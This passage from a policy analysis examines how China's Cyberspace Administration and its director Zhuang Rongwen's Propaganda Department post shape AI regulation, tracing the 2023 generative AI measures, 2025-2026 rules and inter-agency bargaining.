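The two most recent sets of rules are less openly ideological. The 2025 labelling measures require providers to mark AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to do so with both visible and hidden labels. The labels serve the Party's interest in controlling false information, but they also help people tell whether a picture is real.

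The rules on human-like interaction cover AI companions and similar services that offer lasting emotional contact. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft alone on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April 2026. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported that the authorities were responding to growing risks from such services. The rules still control content, but they also address a new kind of concern, dependence on a machine. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists obligations that include content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and special protection for minors and elderly users.

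A further draft, on "digital virtual humans", was open for public comment that spring, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, noted.

### Zhuang's two essays and the Politburo session

Zhuang has set out his programme twice in Qiushi, the Party's main journal of theory. The first essay appeared in September 2018, weeks after he took over the CAC, and responded to a speech by Xi at a national conference on propaganda work. Zhuang complained that the internet had made it harder for the Party's ideological departments to keep "uniform leadership" over the spread of theory. He wanted ministries and other agencies to cooperate "under the leadership of propaganda departments". He mentioned recommendation algorithms only in a list of technologies that the authorities needed better tools to manage. DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online*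 (2018) notes that he said little about cybersecurity or the digital economy, which were also part of his job.

AI has a much larger place in the December 2026 essay. Zhuang wrote that the authorities used to govern mainly information and now also govern data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf). His programme has five parts: Party leadership, propaganda, enforcement, law and technology. He described models and agents as new channels for the Party's message in the propaganda part, and as a source of risks, such as deepfakes and criminal misuse, in the technology part. Toman­age those risks, he called for stronger "value guidance" as well as filing, assessment and monitoring. On enforcement, he reported that the authorities ran more than 60 campaigns during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, removing 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful information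 and acting against 170 million accounts.

In the second essay, Zhuang wrote about the leadership of the Party as a whole and coordination between departments, and no longer mentioned the leadership of propaganda departments. This could reflect the CAC's higher standing after eight years, but the occasion may explain it just as well, because the essay followed a Politburo session on internet governance rather than a propaganda conference.

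Xi chaired the Politburo's 23rd collective study session on 28 November 2025. *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reproduces the official report in Chinese and English. Xi wanted "positive voices" and mainstream values to shape the internet, and core socialist values to be promoted there. His remarks on AI take up one short paragraph. He said new technologies made internet governance harder but also offered new support for it. He wanted to encourage their development and improve a system of security supervision that distinguishes between grades and categories. CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* concludes that Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. One paragraph is limited evidence for that conclusion, though the CAC has acted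 in line with it. In March 2026 it co-organised a media forum on using AI to produce and spread "positive energy", which Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes.

Zhuang's essay repeats parts of Xi's paragraph on AI almost word for word, including the phrase on supervision by grade and category. That phrase had already appeared in the joint opinions and the recommendation rules of 2021, so in 2025 Xi was endorsing a method that the CAC had been using for four years.

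Zhuang also quoted Xi as telling the session that if the Party cannot pass the test of the internet, it cannot pass the test of staying in power for the long term. The published report of the session does not include this sentence. If Xi did say it there, senior officials are working from a fuller text than the public has seen.

### Documented and inferred channels

Public joint documents, leaders' speeches, campaign notices and appointments each show ideological priorities reaching the CAC or passing through it. No public record shows the Propaganda Department telling the people who draft AI rules what to write. The claim that it does so is an inference from Zhuang's two posts and the shared vocabulary.

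Outside accounts of the drafting process neither show such instructions nor rule them out. According to Sheehan, one of the CAC's bureaus writes the first draft with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and relevant ministries and agencies, next to the public, and finally back to the ministries. The Propaganda Department could comment during the internal rounds, or Zhuang could pass on its wishes himself.

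The CAC does not name the bureau in charge of each set of rules, but the address for public comments can suggest which one it is. Sheehan concludes that the CAC's bureau for internet law drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and that its cybersecurity coordination bureau wrote the draft rules on generative AI. Comments on the human-like interaction rules went to a bureau for network management technology. Judging by their names, these are legal and technical offices. Their staff would know the Party's set phrases from earlier rules and could have written the ideological clauses without being told to.

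## How much does the shared leadership explain?

Zhuang's two posts may give the Propaganda Department a way to influence the CAC's rules. But the CAC also answers to the Commission, and it has to deal with ministries, experts and companies. Of three studies of the agency, one emphasizes the propaganda system, another the Commission, and the third bargaining over the rules.

### Propaganda, the Commission or bargaining

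DigiChina's 2022 study argues that the CAC's tie to the propaganda system has lasted, partly through their shared leadership. If so, the Party gave broad new powers to an organisation shaped by censorship, which would likely see a new technology mainly as a threat to the Party's message. The rules on recommendation algorithms fit this well, since they began with the complaints about Toutiao. However, the study is mostly about the CAC's legal status, and its warning that Party control could politicise the agency's decisions concerns more than propaganda.

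If the Party created the Commission to coordinate agencies outside the propaganda system, as Sinopsis believes, then the CAC's authority comes from the Commission, and the CAC director's propaganda post is secondary. Smith and Logan, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2018, found that more than 20 agencies had been involved in running China's internet since 1994, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau.

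Smith and Logan write that even after 2014 the CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, and that this hindered the introduction of the Cybersecurity Law. They name the public security and industry ministries and the Propaganda Department. Lu and Xu, who ran the CAC in those years, were both deputy heads of the Department, so sharing a leader did not stop the two bodies from competing. But Smith and Logan do not describe a particular dispute between the two.

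Sheehan's 2024 study traces the clauses of the finished AI rules back to their origins. He concludes that Xi and other top leaders set the general direction but were not the main authors. Officials, scholars, journalists and companies worked out the details, within limits set by Party ideology.

The filing system is an example. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's leading search engine. A legal scholar, Liu Deliang, responded by calling for a register of algorithms. Years later, during the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rules, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use. Sheehan cannot say whether either suggestion gave the CAC the idea. By 2023 officials were using the register almost as a licensing system, withholding acceptance until they considered a model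 safe.

The CAC needed outside help because it knew more about controlling content than about AI. In 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, led by a think tank under the industry ministry. Sheehan also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors in one meeting because CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail.

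These explanations overlap. Sheehan agrees that the early rules were mainly about controlling content, and he treats the clauses on workers and competition as additions. The explanations are easier to tell apart where ideology and economic interests conflicted, as in 2023.

### From the April draft to the July measures

The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published on 11 April 2023, required generated content to be "true and accurate" (translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). No developer could guarantee this, because a language model produces likely sequences of words, which can be fluent but false. The draft also required developers to ensure the accuracy of their training data, which usually contain far more text than anyone could check. A mid-2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment calls the standard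 "effectively impossible".

The final measures followed on 10 July.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
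| Research and development | Named among the activities covered | Exempt if the service is not offered to the public |
| Security assessment and filing | Required for every public service | Required only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
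| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine |
| Core socialist values | Content must reflect them | Providers and users must adhere to them |
| National security and image | Not named in the list of banned content | Content that harms either is banned |

The CAC softened requirements that developers could meet only at great cost, or not at all, into duties to make an effort. It also dropped a ban on profiling users and narrowed a duty to prevent over-reliance on AI to cover only minors.

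The political demands mostly stayed, and the list of banned content grew in places. Both texts ban subversive and separatist content, and both hold providers responsible as the producers of whatever their services generate. The CAC removed a very vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but added one on content that harms social stability. It also limited the filing duty to services that can sway opinion, so whether a provider has to file depends on its service's political influence.

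The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services* attributes the relaxed accuracy requirements to criticism of the draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Officials were receptive because ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

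Pressure also came from above. In its official questions and answers on the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed Xi's instructions first among its reasons for issuing them, quoting him telling a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The softening therefore fits both the bargaining explanation and the Commission explanation, and the public record does not show whether the lobbying or the instructions mattered more.

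Zhuang's propaganda post cannot explain the softening, because he held it in both April and July. It might help explain why the ideological clauses survived, but probably no Chinese agency would have argued against them.

The Propaganda Department was nevertheless closer to the final measures than the list of signing agencies suggests. The text published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) names seven agency heads, two of whom, Zhuang and Cao Shumin, were also deputy heads of the Department. Cao, a former CAC deputy, had just taken over the broadcasting regulator. Article 16 also lists the press and publishing authorities among those that supervise generative AI, and at national level that authority is the Department itself, acting under one of its state names.

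Under Article 2, any separate state rules on using generative AI in news publishing, film and television production, and the arts take precedence over the measures. The Department regulates the press, publishing and film, so the measures left room for other rules in areas it oversees. This exception makes more sense if the Department and the Cyberspace Administration have separate responsibilities than if the Administration is the Department's subordinate.

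### The planning agency and other ministries

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, is the second signatory, after the CAC. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, officials judge influence partly by the order of signatures, which can affect budgets and careers. The paper reads the agency's position as a sign that economic planners had begun to challenge the CAC's dominance of AI policy. The agency was also promoting assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence.

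The planning agency's place in the list of signatories is weak evidence on its own, because the measures name the six agencies other than the CAC in the State Council's usual order. Its signature matters more, because it had signed neither of the CAC's two earlier sets of AI rules. By signing, the planning agency, which is responsible for growth, took on shared responsibility for the CAC's rules.

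By 2026 the planning agency had a wider role. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US-Chinese summit that May, calls the CAC the regulator and the planning agency the coordinator. Sheehan believes the leadership gave the planning agency this task after ChatGPT appeared, but the leadership never announced the decision, and he cannot tell how well the coordination works. The planning agency also leads "AI+", the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. The agency's National Data Administration took over some of the CAC's data work. Its first head came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

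The planning agency did not sign the 2025 labelling measures, but it was again the second signatory of the April 2026 rules on human-like interaction. A month later it joined the CAC and the industry ministry in issuing opinions on AI agents. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the opinions as a familiar attempt to speed up development and strengthen security at the same time.

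Other ministries also claim a role in regulating AI. In August 2026, an industry ministry official announced that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (September 2026) reported that the minister of state security had called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that at least seven Chinese ministries and agencies, as well as the military, have a stake in advanced AI. None of them has clear authority to evaluate its risks.

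The CAC still leads on binding rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling requirements. The CAC's concerns have also broadened. In 2025 two organisations under it, a standards committee and a cybersecurity centre, published a risk framework that covers the loss of human control over AI. This newer work has little to do with propaganda, although Sheehan still describes the CAC as fundamentally focused on content and ideology.

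### DiDi

The CAC cited risks to data and national security as its grounds for reviewing the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021. It stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review. When it fined the company a year later, an unnamed CAC official listed many unlawful practices in a published interview.

The Commission explains the CAC's involvement in this case better than propaganda work does, because it leads such reviews under the CAC's own rules. An agency concerned only with propaganda would have had little reason to take up the case. DigiChina points out that the CAC was also acting in line with a recent Party policy that called for closer scrutiny of data leaving the country. There is less sign that the CAC bargained with other regulators. It issued the draft rule on foreign listings alone, although DigiChina reads the Cybersecurity Law as requiring it to work jointly with them.

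The CAC may have had reasons beyond the ones it stated. DigiChina suggests that DiDi may have angered the CAC by listing in New York after the regulator had asked it to wait. Because the review was long and secretive, DigiChina also suspected that politics mattered more than data security. But even if the motive was political, punishing a company for defiance is different from controlling what people read, and nothing in the case points to the Propaganda Department.

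### Other regulators with the same post

If the CAC's authority came from its head's propaganda post, other regulators whose heads hold that post should have similar powers. *More Officials Appointed to Lead Film and Media Authorities in China* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Covington, can be used to test this. It listed the heads of five media and culture bodies on 30 July 2018, the day before the Party put Zhuang in charge of the Commission Office.

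| Body | Head | Deputy propaganda head? | Main remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting regulator | Nie Chenxi | Yes | Radio and television, except broadcast news |
| Film regulator | Wang Xiaohui | Yes | Cinema films |
| Press and publishing regulator | Zhuang Rongwen | Yes | Press, publishing and copyright |
| Central broadcaster | Shen Haixiong | Yes | Broadcast news |
| Ministry of Culture and Tourism | Luo Shugang | None listed | Online games and internet music, among other things |

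None of these bodies has gained the CAC's range of powers over data, cybersecurity and AI. The broadcasting regulator has co-signed some AI rules, but the CAC led them. Similarly, Zhuang already held the propaganda post at the press regulator, but he gained authority over security reviews and data only when he moved to the CAC.

The broadcasting regulator still had the same arrangement in 2026. Caixin's *Cyberspace Watchdog Official Picked to Lead China’s Media Regulator* (2023) reported that May that Cao had become both its director and a deputy propaganda head. People's Daily Online's *13th China Internet Audio & Video Convention kicks off* (2026) still gave her both titles that April. Cao was a veteran telecoms researcher, so the Party seems to give the deputy propaganda post to whoever runs a media regulator, whatever their background.

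An agency does not gain broad powers just because its head holds a post in the Propaganda Department. The CAC's powers came from legislation and from its position as the Commission's office. An agency can also control content without such a post. The culture ministry reviewed and censored online games under a minister for whom Covington lists no position in the Department.

The comparison is much less informative about how the CAC uses its powers. No AI rules were written under a director without the propaganda post, because Lu's year without it came long before the first such rules. The leadership may also have been willing to give the CAC so much authority partly because a propaganda official ran it. Comparing the CAC with the other regulators cannot settle this, because their work gave the leadership far less reason to expand their powers.

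### Is the post only a matter of rank?

The title may merely mark its holder as a senior official. Several media chiefs have it, it comes first in Zhuang's list of titles because of protocol, and none of the three studies describes his daily work in the Department.

But rank alone does not explain who gets a propaganda post. Covington lists one for the four heads who ran the press, film and broadcasting, but none for the culture minister, who was also a senior official. Zhuang's post also involved real work at first, since the press regulator he ran in 2018 was part of the Department.

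It is less clear what the post has involved since he moved to the CAC. A deputy head presumably learns what the Department wants before outsiders do, and could take account of it in the CAC's rules without receiving an order. Published documents would not show that kind of influence. But Lu presumably had the same access when he ran the CAC, and the CAC still struggled with the Department.
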